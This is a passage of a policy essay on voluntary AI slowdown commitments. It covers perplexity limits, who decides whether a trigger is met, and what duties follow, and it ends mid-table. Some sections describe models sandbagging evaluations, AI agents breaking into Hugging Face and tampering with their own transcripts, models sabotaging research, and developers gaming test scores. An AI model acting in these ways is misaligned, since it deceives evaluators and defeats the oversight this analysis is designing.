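Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. David Manheim objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its scores. Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total error of 200. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 320, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.63. The second company would appear to have already passed the 0.68 to 0.70 range, even though its model is no better.

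Measuring error per byte of text fixes this, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Both models have an error of 0.2 per byte, or about 0.29 bits per byte in the usual unit. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested using bits per byte for comparisons between companies. Boaz Barak and two other OpenAI employees replied to Manheim's objection that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The adjustment is easy, but Manheim thinks a developer acting in good faith shouldn't leave rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

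Agreeing on the test text is harder. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed snapshot of its own code, which most rivals can't use. Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement. Pachocki accepts that code is a poor measure of the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. A common test would need text that none of the companies had trained on. Text written after the models' training data ends would work, but each new set might be easier or harder than the last. Testers would have to run the same older model on both sets to measure the difference in difficulty.

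OpenAI also admits that its held-out dataset is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. The size of the sampling error depends on the number of tokens. Assuming that the error on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 and that tokens are independent, a sample of 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.015, which is three quarters of the width of the 0.68 to 0.70 range. A million tokens would reduce it to 0.0015. Real code is repetitive, so its tokens are not independent and the true standard errors would be larger. Much of the noise cancels when two models are tested on the same text, so a small sample is less of a problem for comparing OpenAI's models with one another than for deciding whether one of them has crossed a fixed limit. Developers could solve this by using more text from more sources.

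### Progress that a limit would miss

Pachocki acknowledges a weakness of the limit: teaching a model to reason step by step after pretraining makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. If developers had adopted a limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, it would have had little effect on OpenAI until the end of 2025.

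Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published on 30 November, estimated how much progress would escape a limit of this kind. He used 19 open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters so that anyone can run them. All were reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured each one's log-perplexity as it stood before post-training, using nine datasets of web text, code and other material that were newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted the equation

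ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

where ECI is the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient c shows how fast scores rise among models that predict text equally well.

Ivanov found that models at fixed perplexity improved by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of AI progress. Progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months (95% interval 16 to 34). Ivanov thinks this might be a reasonable amount of slowing, or even the right amount.

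The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and using web text, code or the mixed material made little difference, which partly answers Ord's objection. But 19 models are a small sample, and newer models also tend to have lower perplexity, so the effects of release date and perplexity are hard to separate. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. He is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models, particularly once a cap has made post-training and longer reasoning the only ways to improve. Companies would then move staff and computing power into those areas, so progress at fixed perplexity could speed up. On the other hand, some open-weight developers may have improved their models by training them on the outputs of stronger closed ones, and a company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

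Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" would allow a second limit to fill the gap, for example one based on a general capability index. That would bring back the problem of benchmarks becoming less useful over time, but two limits together would be harder to avoid than either alone.

A limit on the models that companies build also lets their research continue. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, would rather cap computing power. He argues that developers would keep accumulating better algorithms while they waited, and that a pause might end suddenly if China stole those algorithms. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient, so a company that waited a year at the limit could train its next model with three times the effective compute on the same hardware. The jump could be much larger once AI systems do the research. Successive limits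 would help, because the next model would have to stay within the second limit, but the unused algorithms would give companies more to gain by breaking the agreement.

### How a company could cheat

A company that wanted to stay within a limit would need its model to predict the test text badly. Stein-Perlman thinks this would be easy, with almost no loss of useful ability. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so it has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

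A developer could also cheat more subtly. Suppose a model's true log-perplexity is 0.68, and its developer adds a step that moves 3% of each correct token's probability to nonsense. The score would rise by −log 0.97, or 0.03, to 0.71. The model would be just as useful, and the developer could remove the step after the test. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. An evaluator who saw only the reported score would miss the sabotage, but one with access to the model could look for added steps, choose the test text without warning, and train the model briefly on ordinary text to see whether the score dropped suspiciously fast.

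### How other developers responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed the figures and called perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on. Publishing the figures put OpenAI at a disadvantage because they show competitors how advanced its models are.

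Microsoft went furthest of the other developers. Suleyman reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He also committed Microsoft to publishing its pretraining progress on a common test set, though not to any limit. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. But Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and has a licence to its technology until 2032, as Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia* (2026) notes. Its cooperation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's main rivals would accept.

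The press coverage includes only an indirect reaction from Google: PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers as saying that a low score does not prove accuracy. Mowshowitz called on both Google and Anthropic to publish their scores. Anthropic has said that it prefers evaluations of what models can do, though Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a specific alternative. Anthropic may also have a legal reason for silence, because it recently sold shares to the public and is in a "quiet period" until 14 December, during which new disclosures carry legal risk. In its registration document for the share sale, Anthropic states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing in early December, which set out five elements he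 wants in AI legislation.

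## Deciding whether the trigger has been met

METR could publish its estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, but only Anthropic can declare that it has met its own threshold. A commitment that others are supposed to rely on needs a body they trust to decide whether the threshold has been met, because the parties are unlikely to agree on that themselves.

### Why the parties would disagree

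Most of the evidence is inside the companies. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on a possible intelligence explosion, point out that companies use their research systems internally first, so a lot of automation could happen before outsiders see any of it. Mandatory reporting rules either cover this internal use poorly or don't specify which indicators to report, and voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven. An outsider who suspects a company has met its trigger may have no way to show it.

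Companies also grade themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for their figures on automation. These ratings involve many small judgement calls, and a company that might have to stop training would be tempted to make each one in its own favour. Its rivals have the opposite bias, since they gain if it stops.

Even parties who accept every test result may disagree about which one counts, and the results might also understate what a model can do. A developer could submit a weaker version for testing, or give it less time and worse tools than its own researchers use. A model could also underperform deliberately, without the developer's involvement, if training had taught it that strong results lead to restrictions. The developer might then honestly report the low score. Evaluators cannot simply trust the logs either, because according to Chan and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging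 Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, warns that outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control unless they get deeper access.

### Who could decide

The table compares five possible determination bodies. The ratings are judgements, and the details of an agreement could change most of them.

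| Body | Access | Independence | Speed | Openness to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promisor | Complete | None | Days, if it wants an answer | Very high, since its own revenue is at stake |
| Embedded evaluators | Nearly an employee's | Partial, since the company lets them in and may pay them | Weeks to months | High if the company can end their access |
| Expert panel | Whatever the agreement entitles it to see | High if members have no stake in the answer | Weeks if it already exists | Moderate, through appointments and lawsuits |
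| Regulator | Potentially complete, with legal powers | High from companies, low from the government | Probably months | Moderate to high, through lobbying and politics |
| Automatic numerical rule | Only the chosen data | High once the parties have signed | Days to weeks | Low, except through the drafting and the data |

The party that made the commitment knows the most and could act the same day, but it also has the strongest reason to decide that the trigger has not been met. Publishing its reasoning would let others criticise the decision, though not change it.

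Embedded evaluators come closest to knowing what the promisor knows. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). Staff may share with them whatever they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories but cannot veto publication, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less, and those on the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

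OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

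These evaluators would be well placed to report evidence on whether the trigger has been met, but giving them the power to decide is harder. The announced terms let them publish findings but not order a company to stop. If they could order a stop, employees might become more careful about what they tell them. There is already some evidence of such caution. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties.

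Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, in which the nonprofits would use their own funding.

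Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas big banks have whole teams of resident examiners. This objection is weaker here because checking one trigger is a smaller job than auditing a company, but it would matter more if the trigger combined several measures.

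A regulator could have the power to demand documents without the company's invitation. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring tests before companies deploy new systems internally, or placing supervisors inside companies. Their precedents are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States. They also warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research everywhere except at a favoured company. A regulator could also let every company continue if the government wanted that. In autumn 2026 President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let companies regulate themselves, CNBC reported.

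The case for expert panels and automatic rules rests mostly on experience outside AI safety. In one contract between AI companies, one financial market and one insurance scheme, a lot of money has depended on whether a trigger was met.

### Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI clause

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI used to contain a trigger under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the condition to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" and Microsoft would become its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that is hard to apply in a contract. According to documents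 that The Information described in December 2024, a 2023 agreement replaced this with a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). They also made fewer of Microsoft's rights depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

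The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. In April they announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft (2026) said OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. The statements he collected mention no ruling by the panel.

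Under the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. That made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from the declaration. A company that would have to stop training stands to lose from one, so a slowdown commitment needs to let somebody else ask the panel to rule. Microsoft and OpenAI were also free to drop the condition once they both preferred other terms. A slowdown commitment is meant to protect people who haven't signed it, and an independent panel can't protect them if the signatories can abolish it before it rules.

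### The committees that rule on credit events

The finance industry has more experience with disputed triggers. In a credit default swap, a seller promises to pay a buyer if a named company or government suffers a "credit event", such as a bankruptcy or a forced restructuring of its debt. Until 2009, each buyer and seller had to settle between themselves whether a credit event had occurred. A dispute over one contract could hold up others, because many firms were buyers in some contracts and sellers in others. Five regional committees now decide for everyone who uses the standard terms of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA).

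Any party to a standard contract can submit a question, which the committee considers if enough members accept it. A full committee has ten dealers, mostly large banks, and five other investors. A ruling on a credit event requires 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15, so that neither buyers nor sellers can dominate (ISDA, 2012). If neither answer gets 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers.

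The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) sets out how this review works:

1. Potential reviewers disclose conflicts of interest within one business day. They are senior lawyers, judges or people with at least ten years of relevant experience. None may have worked for a committee member in the three years before their nomination.
2. Supporters of each answer submit their arguments within seven business days of the referral, in briefs of up to 20 pages.
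3. The reviewers may hear oral arguments.
4. Within five business days of the deadline for briefs, a majority of the reviewers chooses the "better answer". They cannot reply that the evidence is inconclusive.

The reviewers may consider only information that was available to the committee when it voted. If important new information appears, they can send the question back to the committee. If they miss their deadline, a new panel restarts the review.

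The committees usually decide quickly. ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review, found that over five years they answered about 57% of 142 questions within 30 days, though some took several months. Most of the people consulted thought the committees got the answers right, but many of those people were committee members.

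The narrow definitions are part of the explanation. On 1 March 2012 the European committee decided unanimously that Greece had not suffered a credit event, according to ISDA's *Credit Event Has Not Occurred with Respect to Recent Questions* (2012). Eight days later, after Greece had used clauses in its bonds to reduce payments to all the holders, the committee decided unanimously that a credit event had occurred, according to ISDA's *Restructuring Credit Event Has Occurred with Respect to The Hellenic Republic* (2012). Greece was in deep financial trouble on both dates, but the committee had to decide whether Greece had taken a specific legal step.

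Narrow definitions can still leave room for argument. In 2025 the packaging group Ardagh agreed on a restructuring with its creditors and completed it on 12 November. All eleven members of the EMEA Determinations Committee agreed that a credit event had occurred by then, but they disagreed about whether it had occurred earlier. They voted seven to four against 7 and 27 October, and six to five against 29 October and 5 November (*Determinations Committee Decision*, 2025).

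In the External Review Panel's *Decision* (2025), issued on 15 December, all three reviewers sided with the minority and chose the earliest date. They found that enough creditors had made a binding agreement by 7 October, even though the deal still had conditions to meet. Counsel for the other side had argued that a credit event could come before completion only if the remaining conditions were administrative, procedural or a formality. The reviewers objected that this test had come in six versions, and that applying it would have required facts the committee didn't have. Drafters of AI triggers should expect the same argument over words like "substantial" and "dramatic".

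The ruling affected contracts with a face value of more than $3.5 billion, according to *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) by Jones Day, the law firm that represented the winning side. Swissinfo reported that some buyers had already closed their trades before the ruling.

The main weakness of the committees is that members often own the contracts they are ruling on. The 2024 review called this the greatest risk in the system and considered adding independent members or sending hard questions to an independent panel. People consulted for the review also said that members hesitate to cast minority votes, because other firms have accused past dissenters of voting for their own profit. An AI panel would also struggle to find independent members, since many of the people who understand frontier research best work for the companies or own shares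 in them. Even independent experts would need protection from lawsuits if their vote could stop a company's main project.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried an automatic rule. In 2017 it arranged insurance that would pay poor countries quickly in a pandemic, partly by selling bonds whose investors would lose money if that happened. For a coronavirus the maximum payout was $195.84 million. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), an outbreak had to meet these conditions:

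- It had caused at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries that the rule covered.
- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- More than 20% of the cases were confirmed.
- The number of cases in the covered countries was growing exponentially.

A private company, AIR Worldwide, calculated whether the World Bank's pandemic bonds and swaps had met the conditions for a payout, and its determinations were final. On 9 April 2020 it found that covid-19 had not met the growth condition, although more than 100,000 people had died worldwide, as the Gulf Times reported. All the other conditions had been met by 23 March. The growth calculation included China, where the fall in new cases outweighed the growth elsewhere, according to Artemis' *World Bank pandemic cat bonds & swaps not triggered for payout yet*.

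The next report, dated 16 April, found that the outbreak had met the growth condition on 31 March. AIR kept to the rule's schedule, which required two weeks of data and allowed three days for the report. The world's poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions and 35,195 by 24 April (World Bank, 2020), 7.6 times as many. A committee divided up the money on 27 April.

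The insurance paid out in full. No investor could have persuaded AIR to change its answer, but AIR also couldn't correct for the effect of China. An AI trigger based on the average progress of several developers could have the same flaw, because a company that was falling behind would hide an acceleration at the leader. Requiring every condition to hold at once also made a late payout more likely. The World Bank's separate cash fund could pay within days of a committee's approval, and had sent $61.4 million to the Democratic Republic of Congo for two Ebola outbreaks. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

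### What a slow decision costs

AI research would continue during a dispute unless the agreement stopped it. If a measure of ability doubles every T months, then over a decision that takes d months it grows by a factor of

2^(d/T)

If the measure doubles every T months and the parties take d months to stop development after the trigger is met, they have to set the trigger no higher than L × 2^(−d/T) to stop before the measure reaches a feared level L. The table assumes that T is four months, slightly less than the 4.5 months training efficiency now takes to double, and covers both hypothetical decision times and the times some real decisions took.

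| Time taken | Growth meanwhile | Highest safe trigger, as a share of L |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Northmoor's panel) | 1.08 times | 92% |
| 17 days (31 March to the payout announcement for the pandemic bonds) | 1.10 times | 91% |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 71% |
| 69 days (7 October to the Ardagh ruling) | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 85 days (start of METR's work at Anthropic to its November report) | 1.6 times | 62% |
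| 6 months | 2.8 times | 35% |

A dedicated inquiry might be faster than METR's work, since METR covered more than one question and was not deciding whether a trigger had been met. But METR already had access and the company's cooperation.

The delay runs from when the model crosses the threshold, which may be well before anyone notices. Northmoor, the invented company, tests its models every three months. A model that crosses the threshold just after one test could go undetected until the next, and the panel then takes 14 days to decide. Over those three and a half months the measure grows by a factor of 1.8, so the trigger can be set no higher than 55% of the feared level. With monthly tests, it could be set at 78%.

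These figures assume that T stays constant, which is doubtful if automation is speeding up research. If T fell to two months, the measure would grow eightfold during a six-month dispute, and the parties would have to set the trigger at 12.5% of the feared level. They could not know T in advance, so a short deadline is safer than a carefully calculated margin.

A slow procedure also hurts the company. If the parties allow six months for a decision and the panel needs only two weeks, the company has to stop about five and a half months earlier than necessary. Companies that want a high trigger should therefore want quick rulings and be willing to give the panel data in advance.

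The formula works for time horizons or effective compute, but not for percentages, which can't keep doubling. To set a trigger as a percentage, the parties would need to forecast the whole curve. If the level they feared was AI leading 90% of Anthropic's research, and a decision took four months, they would have to set the trigger at 50%, based on the rough curve drawn earlier.

### Burden and standard of proof

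An agreement should specify who bears the burden of proof and what standard of proof applies. The burden determines who loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, and the standard determines how convincing the evidence must be.

METR's estimate shows why the standard matters. Suppose the only question is whether Anthropic's rate of progress has at least doubled. If one treats METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution around its estimate of 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or higher.

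| What the agreement requires | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A challenger shows that a doubling is more likely than not | Training continues |
| A challenger shows at least a 25% chance of a doubling | Training stops |
| The company shows that a doubling is less likely than not | Training continues |
| The company shows with 90% confidence that there was no doubling | Training stops |

With this much evidence, the standard of proof matters more than who bears the burden, but that changes when evidence is scarce. If a challenger has to prove the company has met its trigger, the company can win by keeping its data secret. The credit committees have this problem because they are allowed to use only information they can publish. According to the 2024 review, a credit event might occur without enough public evidence to prove it.

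Credit committees can accept this because much of the relevant information about a borrower is public. For AI research, the burden should fall on the company, since it has most of the evidence and can produce it easily. An AI panel should also be able to examine confidential data. If a company refuses to hand over a record or confirm what its staff said, the panel should be allowed to assume the evidence would have hurt the company's case. Otherwise, under a rule like OpenAI's on employee statements, a company could weaken the evidence against it by declining to confirm those statements.

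### What happens during the dispute

Under "continue unless shown", a company keeps training until the determination body finds that it has met the trigger. Under "slow unless cleared", a credible claim that the company has met the trigger starts a temporary slowdown, which ends if the body finds otherwise.

If the company can continue its work while the parties dispute whether the trigger has been met, it gains a week of progress for each week the dispute lasts, so it has reason to contest every measurement and hand over documents late. If it has to slow down first, it will want to produce the evidence quickly. Slowing down first also prevents most of the progress that would otherwise occur during the dispute, so the parties can set the trigger closer to the level they fear. They still need a margin for progress made before anyone claims that the trigger has been met.

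Credit markets already use a rule of this kind for bankruptcy. A petition to wind up a company counts as a credit event if the court doesn't dismiss it within 30 days. The reviewers in the Ardagh case noted that this holds even if the court dismisses the petition on day 31.

The obvious objection is that false alarms would be expensive. Let p be the chance that a claim is correct, h the harm from a month of training that should have stopped, and c the cost of a month's needless slowdown. Slowing down first is better if

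p × h > (1 − p) × c

The harm has to be more than 1.5 times the cost at p = 40%, and more than 19 times the cost at p = 5%. Slowing down first therefore makes sense only if weak claims can't start the process. An agreement could require a test score above the threshold or a signed statement from the embedded evaluators, so that a rival's complaint alone wouldn't be enough. The temporary duty could also be a light one, such as a ban on starting larger training runs while existing work continues.

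Companies are more likely to sign a commitment with a "continue unless shown" rule, and this is the better rule if the trigger is far below the feared level and the decision takes days. It is much riskier if the decision could take months. A late ruling on Ardagh could still make sellers pay what they owed, but a late ruling on AI research could not undo what a company's researchers had learned from building a model, even if it made the company delete the model.

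### Deadlines and appeals

A deadline needs a default outcome. Under the credit committees' rules, a new panel replaces reviewers who fail to decide in time, so the question could in theory stay open indefinitely. Committee members can also vote for an extension, as they did in the Ardagh case. In an AI agreement, a missed deadline should mean that the trigger counts as met, because otherwise whoever caused the delay would benefit from a "continue unless shown" rule.

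Appeals raise the same issue if they suspend the duty to slow down, because they add to the delay. If Northmoor's panel took 14 days and an appeal took two more months, the measure would grow to about 1.5 times its initial level before training stopped, compared with 1.08 times without the appeal. An agreement can keep the slowdown in force while the company appeals.

There still needs to be a way to correct mistakes, particularly with a new kind of test. The pandemic bonds allowed no appeals, but AIR repeated its calculation every week, so a "no" on 9 April became a "yes" a week later. An AI panel could likewise reopen a case when someone produces new evidence, such as proof that test questions had leaked into the training data, but it shouldn't have to reopen one because the company describes the old evidence differently.

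## What the promise requires once triggered, and when it ends

Once the determination body rules that a company has met the trigger, the duty immediately restricts what the company's staff and computers may do. The AI Futures Project proposes four duties: a complete stop, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a ban on using new models for AI research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. It assumes the US government would impose them, but a company could promise any of them voluntarily. The project would start with the stop, which needs the least preparation, then replace it with either the minimum shares or the ban on using new models for AI research. The risk ceiling would come last, once competent assessors exist.

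### A complete stop

The simplest way to enforce a stop is to make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Suppose Northmoor has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 for customers, 5,000 for safety research and 65,000 for making its models more capable. On the first day of the stop, all its training runs and experiments end, and the 70,000 research chips either serve customers or sit idle. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today.

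Checking that a company has stopped training is fairly easy. Auditors inside the company confirm that its chips are serving customers. They don't have to judge what a training run is for, because every training run breaks the rule. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties are harsh, though it would prefer auditors.

Northmoor could still cheat through its customers. A friendly firm could use Northmoor's models to generate training data and sell it back, or Northmoor could save its customers' conversations and train on them after the stop. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Engineers could also keep finding ways to run the existing models more cheaply, which the AI Futures Project accepts as a weakness of the proposal.

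During a stop, the company gives up its next model and has to find customers for 70,000 more chips, probably by cutting prices. Safety research that needs computing power also stops, because exempting it would force auditors to decide which experiments count as safety research, which would complicate the stop. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project treats a stop as temporary.

A narrower version bans only training runs above a certain size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such limits into chips, so that the hardware blocks an oversized run before it starts. The paper acknowledges that better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, the limit has to fall by two thirds a year to hold the ability of permitted models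 constant. The paper proposes that an expert panel revise the limit, using tests that show when a model matches earlier performance with less computing power.

### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project's example requires companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. On the first day, Northmoor would cut its capabilities teams from 65,000 chips to 5,000, moving 40,000 to customer use and 20,000 to safety research.

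Auditors can check the customer share much as they would under a complete stop. Safety research is harder to check, because most research mixes safety with capabilities and the company understands its own work far better than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project proposes making the company publish the code and results from its safety chips, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. If Northmoor did capabilities research on those chips, it would fund all of the work itself, and every competitor would benefit from the results.

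Publication rules could also lead a company to leave its best methods out of its safety experiments to protect them. The experiments would then study systems unlike the ones it actually uses. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went into capabilities, and raise the share to 25% once the publication rules were working.

Even honest safety research can make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes it advances capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's computing power would, which is a fifth of the safety share. Northmoor's effective capabilities budget would then be 10,000 chips.

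How long such a cut lasts depends on how fast the company's total computing power grows. According to the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of research compute eventually halves the growth rate of time horizons. But a fixed percentage cuts the amount of research compute only once, and the smaller budget then grows as fast as the company's total, so the growth rate stays the same. If Northmoor's computing power triples every year, a budget cut by a factor of k takes log(k)/log(3) years to return to its original size.

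| Leakage, as a share of all compute | Effective capabilities share | Cut from 65% | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13-fold | 28 months |
| 5%, as the AI Futures Project assumes | 10% | 6.5-fold | 20 months |
| 10% | 15% | 4.3-fold | 16 months |
| 25%, meaning all safety research leaks | 30% | 2.2-fold | 8 months |

The last column shows the delay in computing power. A 20-month delay wouldn't stop AI progress for 20 months, because even a small computing budget produces better algorithms. But once AI systems do the research, cutting computing power also shrinks the research workforce.

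The AI Futures Project simulated the 70% and 25% floors, with the same leakage, from the Automated Coder milestone onwards. It concluded that keeping the percentage constant adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, which it considers a drawback because it wants that time later. It proposes measuring capabilities continuously and raising the floors if progress is still too fast.

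ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute may lose less ground to competitors than the size of the cut suggests. For the same reason, the floors are less effective at slowing AI down.

### Research with older models only

Another proposed duty would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. On the first day, Northmoor's researchers would lose access to its newest model and go back to an older one for writing code and planning experiments. Training could continue, and customers could use the new model immediately. The public would get each model before Northmoor's own researchers did, which would give society more warning. The delay would also postpone any chance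 for a model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

The restriction tightens automatically as progress speeds up. If a measure of ability doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model is behind by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. If it doubles every two months, the factor is about 23. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen can therefore expect to give up little by signing. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, progress under this restriction is faster at low levels of ability than under the compute floors and slower at high levels, which is closer to what the project wants.

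Enforcement is more intrusive, because auditors have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it is AI research. A request to fix some code could come from a researcher or from someone working on the billing system. Testing and monitoring a new model may also require using it, but if those uses are exempt, researchers could pass off forbidden work as testing or monitoring. They could also avoid the auditors by using the public version at home.

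A reader of the AI Futures Project's post also saw a problem in deciding when training ends. Northmoor could keep updating a nine-month-old model with answers from its newest one and claim it was still the old model. To prevent this, any further training would have to restart the nine months. The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned.

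### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project prefers a duty that limits risk directly, since slowing down is a means of reducing risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from a company's plans for a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

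What Northmoor would have to do on its first day under this duty would depend on the assessment. If the estimate was 0.6%, nothing would have to change. If it was 2%, Northmoor could stop training, but it could also withdraw a suspicious model from internal use, add monitoring, or switch to a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. A company that found an easy way to make its research safer could continue without slowing down.

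The 1% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. It supposes that a full-speed takeoff (the climb from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything) takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that the ceiling could lower this chance to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. With three companies, that works out at roughly 1% per company per month. The AI Futures Project itself calls this threshold enormously high, and contrasts it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

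A monthly ceiling on risk also doesn't limit the total. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 40% after 17 months and 60% after 30. A company that slows down to meet the ceiling runs that risk for more months. A commitment could avoid this by capping each company's total risk, so that a company that takes longer has to run a lower risk each month.

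This duty is the easiest to corrupt because nobody can check the estimates against an outcome. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. A biased risk assessment looks much like an honest one, whereas an auditor can count chips to prove that a company broke a compute floor. The methods are also immature, and METR's existing assessment of several companies contains no numerical estimates of risk. The AI Futures Project adds that a monthly ceiling gives companies little reason to do safety research that helps only years later.

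### When the duty ends

A duty can end after a fixed period, at a safety milestone, when an outside body clears the company, or when the parties reach a new agreement.

| Release condition | How the duty ends too soon | How it never ends |
|---|---|---|
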